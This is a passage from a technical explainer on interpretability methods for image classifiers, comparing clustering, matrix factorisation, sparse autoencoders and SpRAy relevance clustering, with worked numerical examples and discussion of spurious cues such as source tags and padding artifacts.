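Here uₚq is the weight of concept q at position p, and T(α) is the strength of concept t in the later layer when the earlier layer's rebuilt activations are multiplied by α. The formula adds up the slope of T as α rises from 0 (no activation) to 1 (full activation), whereas TCAV uses the slope at a single point. The formula therefore counts a concept's effect even if that effect has levelled off by the time the activations reach full strength.

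In a test on 20 images, removing the earlier concepts in order of their GIG scores weakened the later concept much faster than removing them in random order. This shows that the scores carry information about the network's computation, although random order is a weak baseline.

The clusters themselves are harder to trust. The researchers set k to eight times the number of channels, which gives 16,384 clusters in the last stage of ResNet-50. The 50,000 vectors therefore average about three per cluster, which is very few for a recurring pattern. The clusters can also be hard to name. One concept used to recognise a foxhound had a folded arm as its best example. The researchers labelled the concept "rounded cone" after looking at the ten nearest examples.

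### Which layer

The shift from colours, edges and textures in early layers to objects in late ones also changes the number of clusters. When Kowal and colleagues analysed ResNet-50 at four depths, the average number of concepts per class fell from about 10 at the shallowest to 3 at the deepest, where the clusters tended to separate the object from its background. These counts depend partly on the method, because the researchers started with 25 clusters at each depth and discarded the small ones using a rule that varied with the number of segments.

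Bäuerle and colleagues found the opposite trend, with fewer groups in early layers. The two results are compatible because small patches can easily share a colour or an edge, but whole photographs seldom share the same mixture of colours and edges. Clustering patches from an early layer is therefore better for finding textures, and grouping whole images by a late layer is better for finding contexts such as people holding fish.

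No layer is best for every purpose. A spurious cue such as a colour cast would probably show up in an early layer, and one such as a typical background in a late layer. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing the layers. Combining several layers, as NAVE does, reduces the risk of missing a cue but requires deciding how to weight them.

### Distance and algorithm

Most of these methods use Euclidean distance, so the main choice is how to scale the vectors first. Dividing each vector by its length discards the strength of the response. Dividing each channel by its maximum keeps the strength but gives every channel the same range. Bäuerle and colleagues justify this by noting that the next layer's weights can enlarge or shrink any channel, so a large activation is not necessarily important. The same argument counts against giving all channels equal weight, since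 the next layer may not use some of them. Only a measure that includes the rest of the network, such as attribution, can distinguish the channels that are used from those that aren't.

The algorithms also make different assumptions. k-means puts every point in a cluster and tends to produce compact clusters of similar spread. Hierarchical clustering starts with each point on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It gives the same result every time, and its clusters are nested, so going from five clusters to ten only subdivides the five. But it takes a lot of computation, because a standard implementation compares all pairs of points. The 800 photographs in the memory example would yield almost 200 billion pairs.

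Density-based clustering groups points in crowded regions and leaves the rest unassigned. Bäuerle and colleagues chose a density-based algorithm, HDBSCAN, because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer contains. It still needs a minimum cluster size, which they left at the default of five. They used its finest clusters instead of its default selection because coarse ones were hard to understand.

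### How many clusters

The *silhouette score* measures how well a clustering separates the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that the point fits its cluster well, 0 means that it lies between two clusters, and a negative value suggests that it is in the wrong one. The score of the clustering is the average over all points.

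In the earlier example, the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 form the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}. For the point 1, a is 1 and b is the average of 8 and 9, so s = 7.5/8.5 ≈ 0.88. The average over the four points is 0.87. If the first cluster is split into {1} and {2}, each of these points scores 0 by convention and the average drops to 0.43. The average silhouette is therefore higher for two clusters than for three. It is undefined for a single cluster, so it cannot show that the data should be left undivided.

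In *Clustering for Explainability* (2024), Lambert, Soni and colleagues used the silhouette score to compare clustering algorithms. For each image, they clustered the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50's last layer by where in the image each channel was active. With k = 5, k-means scored 0.64, two hierarchical methods 0.61 and 0.62, and a Gaussian mixture, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clusters, −0.03. The score favours k-means because it rewards compact clusters, which k-means is designed to find. A high score also does not show that a person would recognise the clusters.

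The score did not identify a best k either, and Lambert and colleagues chose k = 5 arbitrarily. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.52 as they raised k from 3 to 9, but it rose slightly with k when they clustered the channels only by the position of their strongest activation. The falling scores are also not directly comparable, because they compressed the data to k − 1 dimensions before clustering, so each k was scored on different data.

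Separation can be much weaker than this. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wulff, Lanza and colleagues, 2026) clustered the activations of a robot-control model and got average silhouettes between 0.08 and 0.16. Hierarchical clustering divided 24,000 samples into about 15,700 clusters on average, most of them tiny. Compressing the activations to 100 dimensions first reduced that average to 26. When clusters overlap this much, their number depends more on how the data was prepared than on any natural grouping.

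The rules in use give very different numbers:

| Rule for k | Example | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Boubekki and colleagues | usually 5 per image, 10 per class |
| Fixed, then small clusters discarded | ACE; Kowal and colleagues | at most 25 per class |
| Average number of segments per image | HU-MCD | 11 to 20 per class |
| Highest silhouette score | Kowal and colleagues, for regions within an image | varies by image |
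| Multiple of the number of channels | Kim, Han and colleagues | 2,048 to 16,384 per layer of ResNet-50 |

A fixed number of clusters is easy to reproduce but doesn't adapt to the data. Starting with many clusters and discarding the small ones lowers the risk of merging two concepts, but produces duplicates such as ACE's three kinds of ocean. The segment count depends on the pictures, not the network. The silhouette score is at least computed from the activations, though Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that another rule could change their results.

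Some methods set a distance threshold instead of choosing k directly. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, run hierarchical clustering up to a chosen distance, count the clusters, and use that number as k in k-means. In one case, this split a direction that responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws into one concept for the police logo and another for dog fur. The threshold controls how fine the concepts are, so choosing it is much like choosing k.

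For most purposes, the number of clusters, k, is best treated as an adjustable level of detail. An analyst can try several values and check which patterns persist. A watermark that gets its own cluster at k = 10, 15 and 25 is a more convincing find than one that gets its own cluster at only a single value.

### Variation between random starts

Even with k-means++, the clusters depend on the random start. In NAVE's forerunner, two runs with identical settings divided the same photograph of a car differently. When Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten runs, they could see a common segmentation, although the borders moved. They report no significant variation between runs of NAVE, but also name this variability as its main limitation. The large regions are probably safe to interpret from one run, but interpreting a thin region or an exact border takes several.

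Two papers from 2026 measure this kind of consistency for methods related to k-means. *AtomEx* explains a vision transformer by dividing images into groups of pixels, and compares versions of the explanation trained from three random seeds. For each pair of versions, it divides the area that both mark as evidence for the class by the area that at least one marks. The average was 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses, compared with about 0.17 when the second explanation came from another image. Within the shared area, 73% of the pixels for beagles and 87% for school buses belonged to matching groups. Changing the seed therefore affected which pixels were marked as evidence more than how they were grouped.

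*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which use an encoder to predict how concept vectors combine to represent each activation. The alternative computes the best combination separately for each activation. Across two vision and two language models, its matched concept vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, about 18% above the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

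They then clustered the concept vectors of one vision model to see whether broad groups were more stable than fine ones. With about 192 vectors per cluster, the clusters from separate training runs agreed as closely as those from repeated runs of k-means on the same vectors. With three per cluster, agreement fell to 88% of that level, which is a reason to be cautious about very fine clusterings.

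Consistency is also some evidence of correctness. On artificial data with known concept vectors, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more consistent results across runs also produced vectors closer to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. But results can be consistent because every run has the same bias, and hierarchical clustering gives identical results each time it is run on the same data, even if that data is pure noise.

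## Clustering as a restricted form of factorisation

k-means puts every feature vector in exactly one cluster, even if the patch it describes contains several patterns. In the last stage of ResNet-50, one vector may describe both a tyre and the asphalt under it. *Factorisation* methods can describe such a vector as a mixture. They approximate a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables, and k-means turns out to be a special case.

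### One equation, four constraints

Put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per feature vector and one column per channel. Fel and colleagues write all the methods in this family as

A ≈ UVᵀ,

where the k columns of V are the concept vectors and U holds the weights. For a single activation a, this means

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ.

Each method looks for the U and V that make the squared error, ‖A − UVᵀ‖², as small as possible. The methods differ only in their constraints:

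| Method | Constraint | Description of one activation |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One concept, always at the same strength |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The concept vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular | A mixture of all concepts, some with negative weights |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and V contain no negative numbers | A sum of concepts at different strengths |
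| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero weights per row | A few concepts from a long list |

PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Its weights can be negative, so a patch may be represented as "minus two times concept 3", which is hard to interpret. In NMF, concepts can only be added together, like parts that make up an object.

K-means has the tightest constraint, since each row of U has a single non-zero weight, fixed at 1. UVᵀ therefore replaces each activation with the centroid of its cluster, and the squared error is the SSE that k-means minimises. If the columns of U in NMF must also be perpendicular, each row can have only one non-zero weight, because products of non-negative numbers cannot cancel out. Each activation then belongs to one concept, as in k-means, but its strength can still vary.

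### What a mixture preserves

Suppose a layer has two channels, and k-means has found the centroids (5, 1) and (1, 5). The rest of the network computes the class score by subtracting the second number from the first. The activation (4, 2) therefore has a score of 2. Its nearest centroid is (5, 1), so k-means replaces it with (5, 1) and the score rises to 4. A non-negative mixture of the same two vectors rebuilds the activation exactly,

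0.75 × (5, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 5) = (4, 2),

and the score stays at 2. The mixture also shows where the score comes from. The two concept vectors have scores of 4 and −4, so they contribute 0.75 × 4 = 3 and 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

A mixture also preserves an activation's strength. The activation (8, 4) has the same pattern as (4, 2) but is twice as strong. k-means replaces both with (5, 1), while the mixture represents (8, 4) by doubling the two weights it uses for (4, 2).

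The example favours mixtures, because two vectors that point in different directions can rebuild many points in a plane. A real layer may have 2,048 channels, and an analyst may want only 20 concepts, so every method leaves some error. The size of that error does not determine how much the prediction changes. Replacing (4, 2) with (5, 3) or with (5, 1) gives an error of the same length, but only (5, 3) keeps the score at 2. None of the four methods uses the class score to choose concepts, although FACE, a variant of NMF, adds a penalty for changed predictions.

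### Comparing k-means, PCA and NMF

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the penultimate layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these images were presumably crops. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
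| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Change in distribution | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Lower is better for every measure except sparsity.

The relative error is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the activations. PCA was certain to have the smallest error, because a theorem guarantees that no other method with the same number of concept vectors has a smaller squared error on the data used for fitting. It is more informative that NMF's error was within 0.03 of PCA's on all three networks, while k-means had an error 0.11 or 0.12 higher than PCA's. All three methods have large errors, and even PCA's is more than half the size of the activations.

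Sparsity measures how few concepts a method uses for each activation. The paper defines it as the share of non-zero weights, but the table appears to give the share of zeros: k-means, which has one non-zero weight per activation, scores 0.95, consistent with 20 concepts, and PCA, whose weights are almost never zero, scores 0. If there were 20 concepts, NMF used about 11 of them for a typical ResNet-50 activation and six or seven on the other two networks, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

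To measure instability, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired up the most similar concept vectors and compared their directions. A score of zero appears to mean that the directions were identical. PCA did badly on all three networks. One likely reason is that a small change in the data can rotate two directions that explain nearly the same amount of variation. The score may make k-means look slightly more stable than it is. Activations from one class are similar, so their averages can point in similar directions even if the algorithm divides the images differently.

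The last two measures test whether the rebuilt activations are realistic. The change in distribution is roughly how far the rebuilt activations would have to move, on average, for the whole collection to match the original one. The paper calls this measure FID, a name that usually refers to a different distance. Although k-means turns thousands of different activations into a few points, it did no worse than NMF on this measure on ResNet-50. On MobileNetV2 it did worse, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.24 for the other two methods.

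The final measure is the distance from each rebuilt activation to the nearest real one. PCA scored worst, probably because it can produce negative values. The layers that produce these activations often end with a step called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so later layers never receive any.

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise, which is reasonable for an analyst who cares about all five properties. They also give a reason to avoid PCA that the table does not cover. PCA captures variation, so it can miss a pattern that appears in every picture of a class, such as the head in pictures of dogs.

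### ICE: factorising the feature maps

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, were among the first to replace ACE's clustering with factorisation. They objected that ACE works in only one direction. It goes from the network to the clusters, discarding segments on the way, and offers no way back from the clusters to a prediction. Nobody can therefore say how much information the explanation has lost. Their method, ICE, makes the return journey possible:

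1. Run the training images of one class through the network up to the last layer before the averaging step.
2. Make each position of each image a row of A.
3. Apply NMF with a chosen number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50.
4. For a new image, keep the concept vectors fixed and compute only the weights.
5. Multiply the weights by the concept vectors to rebuild the activations, and pass these through the rest of the network.

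Like k-means, NMF alternates between two steps. It finds the best non-negative weights for the current concept vectors, then the best non-negative concept vectors for those weights. Both methods can stop at a suboptimal result, so the starting point matters.

ICE illustrates a concept with the images in which the concept's average weight is highest, and highlights the regions where the weight is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum.

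At this layer, only an average and a linear step remain before the class score. If w is the list of weights that the network uses for the class, concept i contributes

(average of uᵢ over the image) × (vᵢ · w).

The second factor is the same for every image, like the 4 and −4 in the two-channel example. It is also the slope that TCAV uses, so at this layer the TCAV score of any concept with a non-zero slope can only be 0 or 1. ICE's contributions are more informative because they include the size of the effect. ICE can calculate the contribution of the reconstruction error in the same way. In earlier layers, the slope varies from image to image, so ICE has to use an average.

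Zhang and colleagues also ran ICE with k-means and PCA in place of NMF. Of the three methods, k-means gave predictions that matched the original network's least closely. They explain that a cluster label carries the least information because it records which concept is present but not how strongly.

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ICE treats all positions as rows of the same table and uses the same concept vectors for all of them, so two patches of grass with the same activations get the same weights wherever they are. *CRAFT* criticises ICE for tying concepts to places, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as different concepts, but this does not fit Zhang and colleagues' description.

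### CRAFT: crops, recursion and Sobol indices

CRAFT also uses NMF but applies it to pieces of images, as ACE does with clustering. It starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because mistakes can reveal biases. It cuts random rectangles from these images and enlarges them to the standard input size. Rectangles need no grey filler, and many networks are trained on enlarged crops anyway. Enlarging still discards the original scale, so the objection to ACE in the SPACE paper also applies to CRAFT. CRAFT then averages the activations of each crop over all positions and factorises the resulting vectors. A crop that shows both a tyre and asphalt can have a weight for each.

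For the class "chain saw", the concepts included the engine and the blade, but also a human head, jeans, vegetation and a tree trunk. Many of these concepts are part of the setting, like the jerseys ACE found for "basketball".

Some concepts are hard to understand because the network has already merged several patterns. Towards the output, the activations of images from one class become more alike, which helps the network separate the classes but makes the different parts of a class harder to tell apart. For an unclear concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weight for that concept, goes back to an earlier layer and runs NMF again on these crops alone. This recursion produces sub-concepts, which people in a user study generally preferred to the original concept as a description of a given crop. It lets the analyst use a different layer for each concept, but a person still has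 to decide which concepts are unclear.

To rank the concepts, CRAFT replaces TCAV with *total Sobol indices*, a measure from the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. It multiplies the weight of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the class score Y. After many repetitions, the index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other random numbers)] / Var(Y).

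The numerator is the average variance that remains when every random number except concept i's is held fixed. In the two-channel example, the score is 3m₁ − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. Variance grows with the square of the coefficient, so the indices are 9/10 and 1/10. The second concept gets a positive index even though it lowers the score, because Sobol indices measure the size of a concept's effect but not its direction. TCAV records only the direction. Unlike a slope at a single point, Sobol indices also include effects that a concept has only in combination with others.

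On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. This supports the ranking but does not test whether the concepts cover everything the network uses. The advantage over simpler measures also depends on the layer. Fel and colleagues later proved that in the penultimate layer, leaving out one concept at a time and recording the change in the score already gives the best possible order for this kind of test, because each concept's contribution there is a separate term in a sum.

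CRAFT can also show where in a picture a concept occurs, using the derivative of the concept's weight with respect to each pixel. An optimisation produces the weights, so there is no simple formula to differentiate, but CRAFT obtains the derivative from the conditions that the solution must satisfy. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. The network had apparently treated the astronaut's suit as ski trousers. This explanation is plausible, but the concept names are a person's interpretation of the example crops.

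### MCD: clusters become subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* also uses clustering, but it represents each concept as a *subspace*, such as a plane, instead of the single vector used in the methods so far. Tyres, for example, vary in many ways, so their activations may spread over several dimensions. MCD groups the feature vectors of whole photographs with sparse subspace clustering, which HU-MCD later used too. It then runs PCA within each cluster and keeps the main directions, about 44 per cluster on average in a ResNet-50 layer with 2,048 channels.

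Together, the clusters still don't cover the whole activation space. MCD collects everything perpendicular to all of them in a *remainder*. It can then split any activation exactly into one part per concept plus the remainder,

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ + a_rest.

At the last layer, multiplying each part by the class weights w splits the class score in the same way, apart from a constant that does not depend on the image. In one photograph of a police van, two concepts related to the windows and livery contributed most. The other concepts seemed to represent blue lights, a building and tyres. The remainder covered mainly the background and was the only part to lower the score. An analyst using ACE would get no such warning about what the concepts leave out.

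MCD also measures how much of the class weights the concepts cover:

η = 1 − ‖w_rest‖² / ‖w‖².

For example, if w is (2, −1, 2) and the concepts cover the first two channels, w_rest is (0, 0, 2) and η is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. The paper calls η *completeness*, but that word more often means the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that the concepts alone recover. The two measures can differ widely because η doesn't depend on the activations. If the third channel is almost always zero, leaving it out hardly affects any prediction, but η is still 0.56.

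On average over ten classes, MCD needed 4.8 subspaces to reach an η of 0.5, and PCA needed 146.7 single directions. (The paper labels the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues recommend NMF.) At 44 directions each, MCD's subspaces contain about 210 directions in total, more than PCA used. MCD's explanations are therefore shorter, by a factor of about 30, only if a person can understand a 44-dimensional subspace as one concept.

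The example images give some support for that. Sparse subspace clustering separated a golden retriever's head from its fur, while PCA did not and found only one concept that affected the prediction much. With k-means as the clustering step, MCD needed only 2.7 subspaces, but these had 75 dimensions on average and were hard to tell apart because they covered such broad regions.

The remainder can also differ between networks. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached an η of 0.89 on a standard ResNet-50, but only 0.49 on a network with the same architecture and an improved training procedure, leaving out about half of that network's class weights. The second network was more accurate on the ten classes.

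### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have become a common alternative to clustering since Fel and colleagues' 2023 table, which does not include them. The encoder usually computes the weights by multiplying the activation by a matrix and setting negative results to zero. A popular version called TopK then keeps only the K largest weights. The concept vectors, together called the *dictionary*, often outnumber the channels. The largest dictionaries that Choi and colleagues trained had 12,288 concept vectors for layers with 768 channels.

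Analysts typically train one dictionary on images from all classes. A single wheel concept can then cover trucks, buses and cars, whereas ACE would find a separate one in each class. Since each activation can have several concepts, an image patch showing a tyre on asphalt can be assigned both "tyre" and "asphalt" rather than just one.

The extra freedom makes it harder to know whether the concepts are the right ones. In the two-channel example, 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) rebuilds (4, 2) just as well as the mixture of (5, 1) and (1, 5). We therefore cannot tell from a perfect reconstruction which pair the network uses. This problem, called *non-identifiability*, also affects NMF.

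*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines the *concept cone* of a dictionary as the set of all points that its concept vectors can produce with non-negative weights. The cone of (5, 1) and (1, 5) is a wedge that contains (4, 2) but not (6, 0), which would require a weight of −0.25 for the second vector. The cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every activation without negative numbers, so it can rebuild more activations, but only because its concepts are the two original channels.

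A wide cone is thus no sign of good concepts. Rocchi and colleagues confirmed this by comparing a trained autoencoder with an untrained one whose concept vectors were random. They measured how much of a set of directions learned from human labels fell inside each cone. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the untrained autoencoder scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.17. Yet the trained autoencoder predicted much better when the labelled concepts were active, explaining 71% of the variation compared with 32% for the untrained one. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

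The same framework includes k-means, but k-means uses only k points of its cone because its weights cannot vary. The framework also includes PCA, which does not really fit because allowing negative weights turns the cone into a whole subspace.

Because of non-identifiability, autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different concepts. *FaCT* (2025) quotes a stability score of 0.5 for TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. Its own autoencoders, which differed in the number of concepts allowed per activation, scored 0.76 in a middle layer of a DenseNet-121 and 0.70 in a late one. These figures come from different networks and datasets, so they do not show which change affects the concepts more.

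*Archetypal SAE* (2025), the source of the 0.5, proposes requiring each concept vector in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the vectors out of parts of the space where no image's activations fall. For rabbits, it gave separate concepts for the ears, face, body and paws, with more structure than an unrestricted autoencoder found. k-means centroids already meet this requirement, because each one is an average of real activations.

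Choi and colleagues see the encoder as part of the problem, because the dictionary adapts to its errors. ConSDL, their alternative to sparse autoencoders, finds the weights of each activation by *sparse coding*:

minimise ½‖a − Vu‖² + λ Σ uᵢ, with all uᵢ ≥ 0.

The second term keeps most weights at zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small. ConSDL therefore recalculates the non-zero weights without it before updating the dictionary. On artificial data with 3,072 known concepts, the researchers kept the dictionary of an ordinary autoencoder and optimised only the weights in this way. The correlation with the true weights rose from 0.83 to 0.98, so the encoder had left out information that the dictionary could represent.

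Sparse coding alone produces many near-copies of the same concept. Even with the recalculated weights, 5,564 of the 12,288 concept vectors for the vision model CLIP were duplicates. A penalty on similar concepts that are active together reduced the number of duplicates to one. The resulting concepts are also finer. An ordinary autoencoder had one concept for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. As with ACE's three kinds of ocean, it's unclear whether the network uses these distinctions. ConSDL also takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

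In vision transformers, both clusters and autoencoder concepts can be hard to locate. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, point out that these networks mix information from distant patches early on. A concept may be active at a token far from the pixels that triggered it, so that token's patch can suggest the wrong meaning. They use attribution to trace each activation back to the pixels that triggered it, and label the concept by what those pixels show.

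### What clustering still does better

Clustering needs less data and fewer decisions. ACE works with 50 photographs per class, while Choi and colleagues trained each vision dictionary on about 1.2 million images. K-means mainly requires choosing k, while a sparse autoencoder requires choosing the dictionary size, the sparsity and the training details. Rocchi and colleagues found that dictionary size and sparsity affect how well the concepts match human labels.

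A cluster is also easier to inspect than a dictionary entry. It has a definite list of members, so an analyst can count them, look at the least typical ones and check how many come from one hospital or carry a watermark. With NMF or an autoencoder, almost any image may have a small weight for a concept, and analysts usually look only at the images with the highest weights, which can make the rest seem more uniform than they are.

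The case against using k-means to rebuild activations is strong. K-means had the largest error on all three of Fel and colleagues' networks, and the two-channel example shows how replacing a mixture with one centroid can distort a score. But many questions don't require rebuilding the activations. An analyst who suspects that a classifier recognises some horses by the animal and others by a source tag wants to sort the pictures into groups, and having one label per picture helps with that.

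## Clustering attribution maps to find the strategies of a classifier

A classifier can label two pictures "horse" for different reasons even when their activations are similar. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It clusters attribution maps instead of activations, to group pictures by the evidence behind the prediction. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its examiner's body language. Researchers now use the name for classifiers that get the right answer from a spurious cue.

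### Layer-wise relevance propagation

SpRAy usually takes its maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score:

Σ Rₚ = f(x).

Here Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p, and f(x) is the score of the class under study. LRP first assigns the whole score to the output unit for that class. It then works back through the network, and each unit j passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

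Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The contribution zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j.

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1.5 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 3 and 1. If the unit has received a relevance of 8, it splits this in proportion to the contributions, passing 6 to the first input and 2 to the second. If the second weight is −1 instead, the contributions are 3 and −1, and the inputs get 12 and −4. The total is still 8, and the negative share means that the second input counted against the class.

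This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, it divides by 0.1 and assigns relevances of 240 and −232. One variant adds a small number to the denominator, which loses a little relevance. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the version that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their neural network, the positive inputs share twice the unit's relevance and the negative inputs share the unit's relevance with its sign flipped, so the two inputs get 16 and −8 however closely they cancel. The map therefore depends on the rule as well as the network.

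LRP divides a picture's score among its pixels, while the gradient shows which changes to the picture would alter the score. In networks that play the video game Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted the ball itself, while gradient maps highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would change the output most. LRP's shares add up to the score, but that does not make them causal, and deleting a pixel with a relevance of 2 does not necessarily lower the score by 2.

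### From maps to clusters

SpRAy processes one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all maps to the same size, for example 20 × 20, by adding up the relevance in each cell of a grid.
3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours with a weight of 1. For n maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used log n neighbours, or about six for 400 maps.
4. Compute the *Laplacian* of the resulting graph, a matrix that describes how the maps are linked, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
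5. Read the number of clusters from the eigenvalues, and run k-means on the eigenvectors.
6. Inspect the maps and photographs in each cluster.

Steps 3 to 5 are called *spectral clustering*. Let W be the table of link weights and D the diagonal matrix holding each map's total weight. The normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are never negative, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups with no links between them.

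Suppose six maps form two separate groups of three, with a link of weight 1 between every two maps in the same group. Each map's links have a total weight of 2, so L has 1 on the diagonal and −½ for every linked pair. Each group contributes the eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so the full list is 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5. The two zeros mean there are two clusters. The eigenvectors for eigenvalue 0 are constant within each group, so k-means receives only two distinct points, one per group, and separates the groups correctly.

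Real groups are seldom completely separate. If one link of weight 1 joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. Only one is zero, but the largest jump, called the *eigengap*, still comes after the second eigenvalue and so indicates two clusters. If the groups overlap too much, the eigengap disappears. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn from four bell curves whose centres are 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap clearly indicates four clusters, but with 0.8 there is no distinct gap.

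The graph allows clusters with elongated or curved shapes, which k-means would split if it ran on the raw maps. The eigengap also gives a reason for choosing a particular number of clusters, whereas ACE fixes the number at 25. The analyst still has to decide how large a jump counts as a gap.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns in several areas of the picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

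SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used for "horse". One relied on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two relied on a source tag, a line of text at the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse images came from the same horse-themed website and had this tag. Clustering the photographs themselves, or the neural network's maps, produced only one main group. The four groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, not just similarities between them.

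Editing the pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Without the tag, it no longer recognised a horse in a picture it had got right. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the answer changed to "horse".

Comparing performance on pictures with and without a feature can wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on the feature. The neural network also recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but its attribution maps highlighted the horses, many of them facing the camera in mid-jump, and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles.

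The researchers already knew about the source tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse case shows only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The "aeroplane" class is a better test, because they had looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything odd about it. SpRAy then separated a small cluster of aeroplanes against blue sky, in which much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network takes square inputs, and the researchers had padded wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth blue strips, which the network had learned to associate with the class.

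They tested this explanation by making the pictures square in other ways, such as mirroring the edges, cropping, or filling the strips with one colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the aeroplane score. Cropping also removes part of the scene, and noise is unlike anything in the training pictures, so those two results alone would be weak evidence. Mirroring gives stronger evidence because it adds only material from the same photograph. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes and used the padding as a secondary cue.

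### From 20 classes to 1,000, and removing the cue

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) ranks the classes automatically. Each row of a class's eigenvector table is a short list of numbers for one image. The paper clusters these rows several times, using a different number of clusters each time. It scores each result with Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and averages the scores for each class.

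In one dimension, before normalisation, the score is the sum of the squared distances of the cluster means from the overall mean, divided by the sum of the squared distances of the points from their own cluster means. For the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}, the means are 1.5 and 9.5 and the overall mean is 5.5, so the score is 32/1, or 32. For {1, 4} and {7, 10}, it is 18/9, or 2. Analysts start with the classes that score highest. A high score shows that the network treats some images of the class very differently from others, but the reason may be harmless.

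Once an analyst has found a suspicious cluster, Anders and colleagues train a concept activation vector v for the cue by contrasting the cluster's images with other images of the same class. They propose two ways to remove the cue's influence, which they call Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

The first method adds the cue to images of other classes and continues the training. If cars carry the source tag as often as horses do, the tag no longer helps to tell them apart. The second, P-ClArC, leaves the weights alone and inserts a step into the network that replaces each activation a with

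h(a) = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the cue. If v is (1, 0) and z is (1, 3), the activation (6, 2) becomes (1, 2). Every image now has the same value in the direction of the cue, so later layers cannot use it.

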